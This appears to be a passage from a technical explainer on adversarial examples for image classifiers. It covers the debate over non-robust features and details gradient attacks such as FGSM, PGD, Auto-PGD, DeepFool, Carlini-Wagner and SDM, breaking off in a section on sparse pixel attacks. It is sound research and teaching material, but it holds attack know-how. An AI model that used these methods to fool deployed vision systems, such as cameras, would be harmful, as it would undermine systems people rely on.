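A non-robust feature helps predict the label of an ordinary image, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label with a change that stays within the budget. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

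A pattern can be invisible and still predict the class of a picture almost perfectly. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the 150,528 values is on average 0.002 higher in frog pictures than in fish pictures, and varies independently by about 0.1 from picture to picture. A single value barely helps to tell the classes apart. But the sum of all the values differs by about 301 between the classes and varies by only about 39 within each, so a classifier that uses the sum would make about one mistake in 19,000. An attacker who adds 0.002 to every value, half the smallest step of an 8-bit image, turns the average fish picture into the average frog picture. Real pixels are far from independent, so the real numbers would be less extreme, but the example shows that the two accounts can both be right. The linear argument describes how the faint contributions add up, and the features account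 gives a reason why a network would learn to use them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea by training a network on images that look mislabelled. They started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a new label, added a small perturbation that made the network give that label, and saved the altered image with the new label. A person might see a dog labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

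They did this in two ways. In one version they drew each new label at random, so the label had almost no relation to what a person can see in the picture. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "frog". The fixed rule is a harder test, because a network that learned what dogs look like would call every real dog a frog and do worse than guessing. They repeated both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet.

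| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network was never trained on a correctly labelled frog, but it learned something about real frogs from many images perturbed towards "frog". If the perturbations had exploited only accidental quirks of the old network, the new one should not have learned this from them.

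Ilyas and colleagues link this to how adversarial examples carry over between networks. They trained five network designs on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. One would expect this if both effects come from patterns in the photographs that different networks pick up independently.

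### Replies to the relabelling experiment

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, rebuilt the relabelling experiment. Both were sceptical at first but got it to work, so the disagreement is about what the result means.

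Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. When the labels are random, the visible content of an image gives no information about the label, so even a weak trace of frog shape or colour could be enough to learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the randomly relabelled images, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is a lower bound, because a more complex classifier might find more. (Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the reduced ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%.) With the fixed rule, the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% accuracy under the fixed rule is therefore much better evidence for non-robust features than the higher figures for random labels.

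Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that pushed one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten similar networks on the correct one. Changing each value by at most 8/255, the attack fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the images had the same effect on a newly trained network. For an ordinary attack, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran trained a network on his images, with labels by the fixed rule, it scored 2.5% on the real classes. His perturbations were as small as ordinary ones and nearly as effective, but they contained nothing useful for recognising the real classes.

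Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise even when the data has no non-robust features. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A good classifier for this task could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per value. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was enough to flip the network's classification of almost every test image. When he stopped training early, the network did not have this weakness.

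Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept all this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, and say they never meant that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They claim that fixing the bugs will not remove the problem, because standard attacks do exploit useful features. They add that networks trained with the fixed rule learn the non-robust patterns better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures support this only in part. When he repeated the standard experiment with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the network scored 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones that match what people see. With a limit on the largest change instead, the order was reversed, at 23.7% and 40.4%. Evidently, which patterns a network learns better depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

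Another commenter, Eric Wallace, found that networks can also learn from wrong labels without any adversarial perturbation, for example from another network's training errors. Engstrom and colleagues answer that such errors carry information too. A moderately accurate network may label a horse on grass "frog" because it links green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network can learn that link from the mistake.

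### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often each explanation applies. They attacked one network and then tested the resulting images on four others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If the perturbation changed the four networks' outputs about as much as a real change of class would, they counted it as altering features of the data. If the outputs hardly changed, they called the adversarial example a bug of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, a sizeable share of the successful attacks with the smallest budgets were bugs. Above a certain budget, most attacks used non-robust features.

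The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured adversarial images made with a budget of 16/255. Images from a standard attack kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for images made by Nakkiran's method, 85.7% of which returned to the correct label. The measure assumes that networks trained alike learn the same features, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds. With those reservations, the reason a small change is enough depends on its size. The very smallest changes often work through a quirk of one network, while somewhat larger ones mostly work through patterns that many networks share.

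Crawford and colleagues also repeated a companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network uses. In the original experiment, ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave some resistance, which suggested that the weakness lies partly in the data. In the repeat, a network trained this way classified only 2.0% of images correctly under an attack of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly on adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that remained in the rebuilt images.

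*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) extended the relabelling experiment to five sets of medical images. The new networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where it gives 50%. Because Mouton and colleagues drew the new labels at random, Goh's objection applies, and visible features may account for some of this accuracy. They also found that a network trained to rely mainly on robust features scored 76.08% on the tissue images, compared with 88.55% for an ordinary one. This fits the view that non-robust features help, although such training may also lower accuracy for other reasons. All the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and all the networks had the same design.

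Researchers still disagree about how general these non-robust features are. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites Li and colleagues (2023), who argue that the features are shortcuts that help only networks trained on labelled examples.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a third explanation, which builds on the idea that a network stores more features than it has units, so the directions that represent different features overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If each feature $i$ overlaps with a target feature by $c_i$, and the attacker activates it by a small amount $a_i$, the target's activation changes by $\sum_i a_i c_i$. This sum has the same form as the one in the linear argument, with internal features in place of pixels.

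In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis could control how much the features overlapped, and more overlap generally made the networks easier to attack. Gorton and Lewis could not control overlap in a real network, so they counted the active features in the last stage of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. The average was 126 for clean images, 351 after a multi-step attack and 128 after a one-step attack, so not every attack activates many extra features. They think overlap may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they cannot say how much it contributes in real networks. Their account is also compatible with the relabelling result, since the overlapping features that an attack activates may each be useful for some class.

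### What a network uses to recognise a tench

Some surprising cues are visible to people. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets, which score small patches of an image separately and average the scores, ignoring the patches' positions. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the top five for 87.6% of ImageNet test images. This design makes it easy to find the patches that gave the most evidence for a class. For the tench, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to photograph the fish while holding it.

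Fingers illustrate Ilyas and colleagues' starting premise that a network will use whatever predicts the label. They aren't part of the fish, but that alone doesn't make them a non-robust feature, because they are plainly visible.

It is less certain whether ordinary networks also rely on the fingers. When Brendel and Bethge covered the patches that mattered most to a BagNet, the confidence of four standard networks fell faster than when they covered patches chosen by several common methods with full access to those networks. Confidence fell most in VGG-16, the oldest of the four designs, and less in the deeper ones. These comparisons pool many classes and don't show the effect for the tench in particular.

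In a BagNet, the effects of changes in different places add up exactly if the places are more than a patch width apart. In VGG-16, they nearly add up beyond about 30 pixels. So although the response to a bright point of light may be far from linear within its own patch, the effects of several points that are far apart still roughly add up.

If the network on Marcinkevage's poster recognised the tench partly by a hand, light on the fingers could have removed much of the evidence for "tench" without changing the fish. A greenish background would have remained, which is consistent with a bullfrog. This is a guess, and checking it would require the original photograph, the network and the positions of the points.

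## How do the main gradient attacks differ?

Gradient attacks fall into two groups, according to whether the attacker fixes the perturbation budget or the outcome beforehand. The fast gradient sign method, its iterative form, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Auto-PGD look for the perturbation within a fixed budget that raises the loss most. The result for each image is whether the attack succeeded at that budget. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, and the result for each image is the size of that perturbation. An evaluator can use these sizes to calculate the success rate at any budget, but finding each one usually takes more computation.

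### The steepest step

Both kinds of attack use the same calculation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the current image. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g^\top\delta$, and the attacker wants the $\delta$ of a given size that maximizes $g^\top\delta$. The best $\delta$ depends on how the attacker measures size.

If the limit is on the largest single change, the answer is the one from the linear argument above, in which every entry takes the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient:

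$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g^\top\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradients. If the limit is on Euclidean length, the sum equals $\|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$ times the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $\delta$. It is largest when the two point the same way:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g^\top\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

To lower the margin instead, the attacker uses the margin's gradient $g$ and reverses the sign of the step. If the network is linear over the step, the label flips when the budget reaches the margin divided by $\|g\|_1$ for a per-input limit, or by $\|g\|_2$ for a limit on Euclidean length. The three-input network described earlier had a margin of 0.4 and a margin gradient of $(3, -3, -1)$, so $\|g\|_1 = 7$ and $\|g\|_2 = \sqrt{19} \approx 4.36$. The attacker therefore needs a change of $0.4/7 \approx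 0.057$ per input or $0.4/4.36 \approx 0.092$ in Euclidean length.

| Step that brings the margin to zero | Red | Green | Blue | Largest change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | −0.057 | +0.057 | +0.057 | 0.057 | 0.099 |
| Normalised gradient | −0.063 | +0.063 | +0.021 | 0.063 | 0.092 |

Each step is the shortest under its own measure but slightly longer than necessary under the other. The sign step moves blue as far as red, although blue has a third of the effect, because only the largest change is limited and moving blue that far doesn't increase it.

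These two measures belong to a family. If the attacker limits the sum of $|\delta_i|^p$ for some $p > 1$, the best step gives each entry a size proportional to $|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$. With $p = 2$ this is the normalised gradient, and as $p$ grows the entries approach equal size. As $p$ approaches 1, the whole budget goes to the largest gradient entry, the starting point for attacks that change few pixels. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, used a version of this step that also keeps each pixel within its range. They tried values of $p$ from 1 to 2 and set the budget for each network so that its accuracy fell to a third. Values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between perturbations concentrated in few places and smooth ones. Because they had equalised the attacks' strength beforehand, this result doesn't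 show which measure makes a network easiest to fool.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method takes the steepest step for a limit on the largest change, once, with the whole budget:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

In a targeted attack, the fast gradient sign method subtracts the sign of the gradient of the target class's loss. It needs only one back-propagation pass. The method is exact for logistic regression, where no other perturbation within the size limit is more effective, but for a deep network it is only as good as the linear approximation of the loss.

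Goodfellow and colleagues got an error rate of 99.9% on a shallow softmax classifier for handwritten digits with $\epsilon = 0.25$. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 they got 87.15% with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The CIFAR-10 budget is hard to compare with later ones because they applied it after preprocessing that left the pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. None of these networks had any defence.

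Carlini and Wagner stress that the fast gradient sign method was designed for speed, not to find the smallest perturbation. It moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full $\epsilon$, even when half of that would be enough. If the loss is curved, such a long step can also carry the image past the region where the classifier mislabels it.

### Many steps: the iterative form

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, divided the long step into short ones and computed a new gradient after each:

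$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\right)\right\}$$

After each step, clipping returns each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the permitted pixel range. "Adversarial examples in the physical world" calls this the basic iterative method. On the scale of 0 to 255, the paper used a step size of $\alpha = 1$ and took $\min(\epsilon + 4,\, 1.25\,\epsilon)$ steps, which is 10 steps for $\epsilon = 8$ and 20 for $\epsilon = 16$. Taking more than $\epsilon$ steps gives pixels time to change by the full $\epsilon$ even if they don't move in the same direction at every step.

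The three-input network shows why this can matter. At the earlier pixel $(0.4, 0.1, 0.1)$, the frog unit is off and the margin gradient, $(2, -1, 0)$, is zero for blue. With a budget of 0.12 for each input, a single sign step lowers red by 0.12, raises green by 0.12 and leaves blue unchanged.

| | Red | Green | Blue | Fish logit | Frog logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | fish |
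| One step of 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.26 | fish |
| One step of 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.08 | fish |
| Two steps of 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.32 | fish |
| Three steps of 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.38 | frog |

The first short step switches the frog unit on, and the gradient then also has an entry for blue. The label hasn't changed after two short steps, because blue has moved only once. In the third step, clipping keeps red and green at the edge of the budget while blue reaches it too, and the label changes. Some versions of the method set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so here they would stop after two steps and fail.

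Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Google's Inception v3 network. Even with the smallest budget, 2 on the scale of 255, the one-step method halved the network's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed about the same until the budget reached 32, and approached zero only near 128, where people can no longer recognise the pictures either. The iterative method fooled the network more often than the one-step method at budgets below 48, but didn't improve further above that.

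"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" also tests a targeted version of the attack, which descends the loss of the class the network considers least likely. The motivation was that untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Even with fairly small budgets, the targeted version made the network misclassify most images, so a distant target can be within reach of an attacker who takes many steps. A bullfrog is a similarly distant target for a photograph of a tench.

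### Random starts: projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the iterative update but began from a random point within the budget:

$$x_0 = x + \text{random perturbation}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. When the budget limits the largest change, the projection is the clip that Kurakin and colleagues used. When the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the program scales the whole perturbation down until it fits. The name includes "descent" because the method descends the negative of the loss.

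A random start moves the image away from the original point, where the gradient may be zero or misleading. It also lets the attacker try again from a different point. An image then counts as resistant only if every attempt fails.

The loss within the budget has many separate peaks, so such a simple search might have stopped at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the attack from 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The peaks it found were almost equally high, with no extreme outliers. They were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the perturbations that led to them were nearly at right angles to each other. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so no single step along that gradient could have found them.

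Because the peaks had similar heights, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher ones than PGD. They tested this on networks they had trained on adversarial examples from PGD. The table gives the share of images still classified correctly, with a budget of 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
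| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

On CIFAR-10, going from one step to 20 lowered the network's accuracy by another 10 points. On the digits, going from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Using 20 restarts of 40 steps each lowered it by 2.8 points, so the restarts fooled the network on some images that the longer run missed, but they took eight times as many gradient computations.

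The gap between one-step and many-step attacks is much larger on networks trained only on one-step adversarial examples. With large budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that such a network learns to recognise the narrow set of images that the one-step method produces and has no resistance to PGD. They also mention an earlier paper that tested a defence only with the one-step method and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. This cannot be real resistance, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey. With small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step does nearly as well as many.

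### An adaptive step: Auto-PGD

PGD leaves the user to choose the step size $\alpha$. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, explain why keeping it fixed is a problem. Since $\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = g_i/|g_i|$, a sign step is an ordinary gradient step that divides each entry by its own current size. Ordinary gradient steps shrink near a peak because the gradient does, but sign steps stay the same size. If a pixel's best change is 0.125 and the attack moves in steps of 0.01, it will alternate between 0.12 and 0.13 and never come closer than 0.005. Smaller steps reduce this error but may not travel far enough to find a good peak.

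Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to begin with large steps and shorten them only when progress stalls. With $d_k$ as the steepest direction, the sign of the gradient or the normalised gradient, the update is

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + \eta\, d_k\right)$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\right)$$

The last term is momentum, which adds a quarter of the previous move and steadies the path while the steps are large. The step size $\eta$ starts at $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross a pixel's whole allowed range in one step.

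The program reviews the step size $\eta$ at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The program halves $\eta$ if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss. It also halves $\eta$ if the best loss has not improved since the last review, unless it halved $\eta$ at that review. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far. The reviews come closer together towards the end, so a run moves from exploring the whole budget to refining one place in it. The user chooses only the number of steps, and a longer run explores for longer.

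Croce and Hein first compared Auto-PGD with PGD at seven fixed step sizes, from $2\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/100$, on four trained networks. PGD had the same momentum as Auto-PGD and ran for 1,000 steps, but its loss levelled off below Auto-PGD's at every step size. A high number of steps is therefore weak evidence that an attack was strong.

They then compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on the 43 networks mentioned earlier. The six versions combined three step sizes with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, on 37 with the margin and on 35 with their own divided margin. This is a strict test, since the best of the six could be a different version for each network. Most of the exceptions were networks with gradient masking, where a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ worked best.

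| Average share still classified correctly | Cross-entropy | Margin | Divided margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, most effective version | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The adaptive step improves the attack by one or two points on average. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the margin loss improves it by more than four, whichever step rule the attacker uses. But under a limit on Euclidean length, Croce and Hein found only small differences between the losses.

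### How much the loss can matter

The attacks differ much more on some individual networks than they do on average. Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks, all with a budget of 8/255, show the range. Mądry and colleagues trained one, Zhang and Wang published another in 2019, and Pang and colleagues published the third in 2020. The figures are again shares of images still classified correctly.

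| Network | Cross-entropy, one run | Divided margin, five restarts | Divided margin, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Zhang and Wang | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |

The choice of attack hardly matters on Mądry and colleagues' network, which fits their conjecture. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have reported nearly 90% resistance for Pang and colleagues' network, which actually has none. Restarts could account for a little of the difference, but twenty restarts changed the result by less than three percentage points in the tests on digits.

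For the column with nine targets, Croce and Hein ran a separate targeted attack towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and counted a success if any of them worked. This beat the untargeted attack in 35 of 36 cases outside the handwritten digits. An untargeted margin attack raises the score of whichever wrong class is currently highest, and can get stuck at a local maximum where that class still scores below the correct one. Targeting each class separately means the other classes are tried too. On the digits, the untargeted attack was usually stronger.

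### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation can ask how far the image is from the boundary where the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier with two classes, for which the answer is exact. If $f(x)$ is the margin and $g$ its gradient, the shortest way to the boundary runs straight along the gradient:

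$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g$$

The step's length is $|f(x)|/\|g\|_2$, the same quotient as in the steepest-step calculation. For a network, the method treats the margin as linear, takes this step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. This is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function, applied to the margin. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so the program finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

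In the three-input network, one step is enough. It moves the original pixel to $(0.537, 0.463, 0.221)$, where both logits are 0.611, and the extra 2% brings the margin to $-0.008$.

With many classes there are many boundaries, and DeepFool goes for the one that looks nearest. For each wrong class $i$, the program divides the gap in logits by the length of the gradient of that gap,

$$\frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_i)\|_2}$$

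and moves towards the class with the smallest result. This need not be the runner-up. Tench led coho by 4.9 and bullfrog by at least 7.5 on the GoogLeNet photograph. Suppose the second gap is exactly 7.5 and its gradient has a length of 20, while the first gap's gradient has a length of 10. Bullfrog would then be the nearer class, at 0.375 against 0.49. (The gradient lengths are invented.) For a limit on the largest change, the method divides by the sum of absolute gradients instead and takes a sign step. The search is greedy, so nothing guarantees that it finds the smallest perturbation.

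Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation's Euclidean length as a fraction of the image's own length and compared their results with those of two earlier attacks.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method | Szegedy and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
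| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations were about 25 times shorter than those of the one-step fast gradient sign method. That comparison disadvantages the sign method for two reasons. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same perturbation size for every image, large enough to fool 90% of them. They also measured Euclidean length, and a sign step is not the steepest step of a given Euclidean length. The comparison with Szegedy and colleagues' attack is fairer because both methods minimise Euclidean length. DeepFool found slightly shorter perturbations than that attack in a small fraction of the time.

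Part of the computation DeepFool needs depends on the number of classes, because each step requires a gradient for every wrong class the program checks. The attacker also can't choose which wrong label it produces, at least in this form, because it always takes the nearest.

### A price on size: Carlini and Wagner's attack

The condition that the label must be $t$ is hard to handle with gradient methods, because the label changes abruptly rather than smoothly. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared length and the loss for label $t$, and repeated the search with different weights until they found the shortest perturbation that produced the label $t$.

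Carlini and Wagner kept this plan but replaced the loss with a difference of logits. Their attack for Euclidean length solves

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $z$ are the logits of the altered image. The tanh formula described earlier keeps the pixel values within range.

The constant $c$ sets the weight given to a wrong label relative to a short perturbation. In the three-input network, with frog as the target and $\kappa = 0$, the sum is smallest at $\delta = -cg/2$ as long as the label is still "fish", where the margin is $0.4 - 9.5c$. With $c = 0.02$ the margin is 0.21, and the attack fails because $c$ gives too little weight to changing the label. At $c = 0.042$ the margin reaches zero, and the perturbation is the same as DeepFool's first step, 0.092 long. The program has to find this value by trial, repeating the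 whole search for each $c$.

The outer maximum removes the reward for increasing the target's lead once that lead reaches $\kappa$. Without it, a value of $c$ that is too large would move the image past the boundary. At $c = 0.1$ the perturbation would be 0.218 long, more than twice the necessary length. With the maximum in place and $\kappa = 0$, the search stays at the boundary for any larger $c$. An attacker who wants a confident mistake, for example one that will also fool another network, can set $\kappa$ higher and accept a longer perturbation.

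The attack succeeded even when the target was the hardest label for each image, including on networks trained with defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In one extreme case on ImageNet, a version of the attack made Inception v3 mislabel an image by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

Tables in later papers often use the name "CW" for a different attack from Carlini and Wagner's original. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin objective and kept PGD's fixed limit on perturbation size. This attack left 46.8% of their CIFAR-10 images correctly classified after 30 steps, slightly more than the 45.8% left by PGD with cross-entropy after 20, so the margin objective showed no clear advantage on a network trained against cross-entropy attacks.

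### Attacks since Auto-PGD

Recent attempts to beat Auto-PGD have mostly changed the loss. One example from 2025 is Yu and colleagues' rescaling of the logits for each image, described earlier. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a fuller comparison in *SDM*. Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) addresses the problem that a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label. Liu and colleagues call images that have a high loss but are still classified correctly "high-loss non-adversarial examples".

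A higher cross-entropy loss does not always mean that an attack has succeeded, as two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image show. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.3% and the strongest rival 20.2%, so the label is still right, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 34.7% but a rival has 57.5%, so the label is wrong, although the loss is only 1.057. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first version, even though it does not fool the classifier. On a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks, PGD failed on 190 images that a Carlini and Wagner attack could get misclassified, although PGD's images had the higher average loss. SDM failed on 20 of those 190.

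SDM uses the same sign steps as PGD but changes its objective in stages. The opening stage lowers the probability of the correct class, $p_y$. In each later stage $n$, as long as the attack is failing, it maximises

$$-\,\frac{p_y - p_\tau}{p_\tau - p_{(n)} + \zeta}$$

where $p_\tau$ is the highest wrong probability, $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$th highest of all, and $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is the gap that the attacker has to close. The denominator rewards taking probability away from the weaker classes, so that it can go to the strongest rival. After five stages the cycle starts again from the image it has reached. The formula resembles Croce and Hein's divided margin, with probabilities in place of logits.

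Liu and colleagues ran each attack for 500 steps with a budget of 8/255. The table averages each attack's success rate over four ways of training a ResNet-34 to resist attacks, so a higher figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3% | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| Auto-PGD | 50.1% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner, fixed budget | 52.5% | 75.8% | 77.7% |
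| SDM | 54.3% | 77.4% | 80.2% |

SDM beats Auto-PGD by 4.2 to 4.5 points here, and by 3.9 to 4.6 on a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. Under a limit on Euclidean length, its lead averages about 5 points. However, Carlini and Wagner's objective accounts for more than two points of the ResNet-34 lead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and nearly two on Mini-ImageNet. Auto-PGD's figures are so close to PGD's that Liu and colleagues probably ran it with cross-entropy. If so, SDM's own design adds closer to the 1.5 to 2.6 points by which it beats the Carlini and Wagner version.

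The lead also depends on the network and the budget. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, it was 1.5 points at 8/255, compared with about 5 for the other three training methods. In Liu and colleagues' results, Auto-PGD is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upwards, for example at 92.93% against 92.63% for SDM, although they write that SDM was strongest at every budget they tried. Almost every image is misclassified at those budgets anyway.

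Liu and colleagues also report that SDM needs fewer steps, and that Auto-PGD is clearly inadequate with 20 or fewer. But in those short tests they divided Auto-PGD's steps among five restarts, so a budget of 20 left only four for each run. Auto-PGD spends the first fifth of a run exploring with large steps, so it can do little in four. A single run of 20 would have been a better comparison. SDM also has more settings. Auto-PGD's user chooses only the number of steps, while SDM's must choose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps. Liu and colleagues found the best values by experiment, and they expect that a new network or dataset may need different ones.

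Tao and colleagues changed the step instead of the loss. Their attack, AdaMI, accumulates momentum and divides each entry by the typical size of its recent momentum. A sign step divides by the size of the current gradient instead. They prove that AdaMI converges on convex problems, but the loss of a deep network is not convex. They report clear gains in how often the adversarial examples also fool other networks, but they do not claim that AdaMI beats Auto-PGD on a network whose weights the attacker knows.

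## What if only a few pixels may change?

Laser points alter few pixels, but they can push each one to the limit of what the camera records. A suitable budget therefore limits the number of changed pixels to $k$ but lets each take any value from 0 to 1. An attack under this kind of budget, called a sparse attack, has to choose which pixels to change and what values to give them. Choosing the pixels is harder, because there are about $4 \times 10^{75}$ ways to pick 20 pixels from a 224 by 224 image.

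Researchers count either changed pixels or changed colour values. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, point out that many sparse attacks count colour values, although changing any of a pixel's three values changes the pixel. A budget of 20 pixels therefore allows changes to 60 colour values. For a point of light, the pixel count is the better measure because the light covers at least one whole pixel.

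### The saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built an early sparse attack around the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which every class score changes with every input. For a network that sorts images of 784 pixels into ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries. The attacker picks a target class $t$ and needs two numbers from the table for each pixel $i$:

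$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

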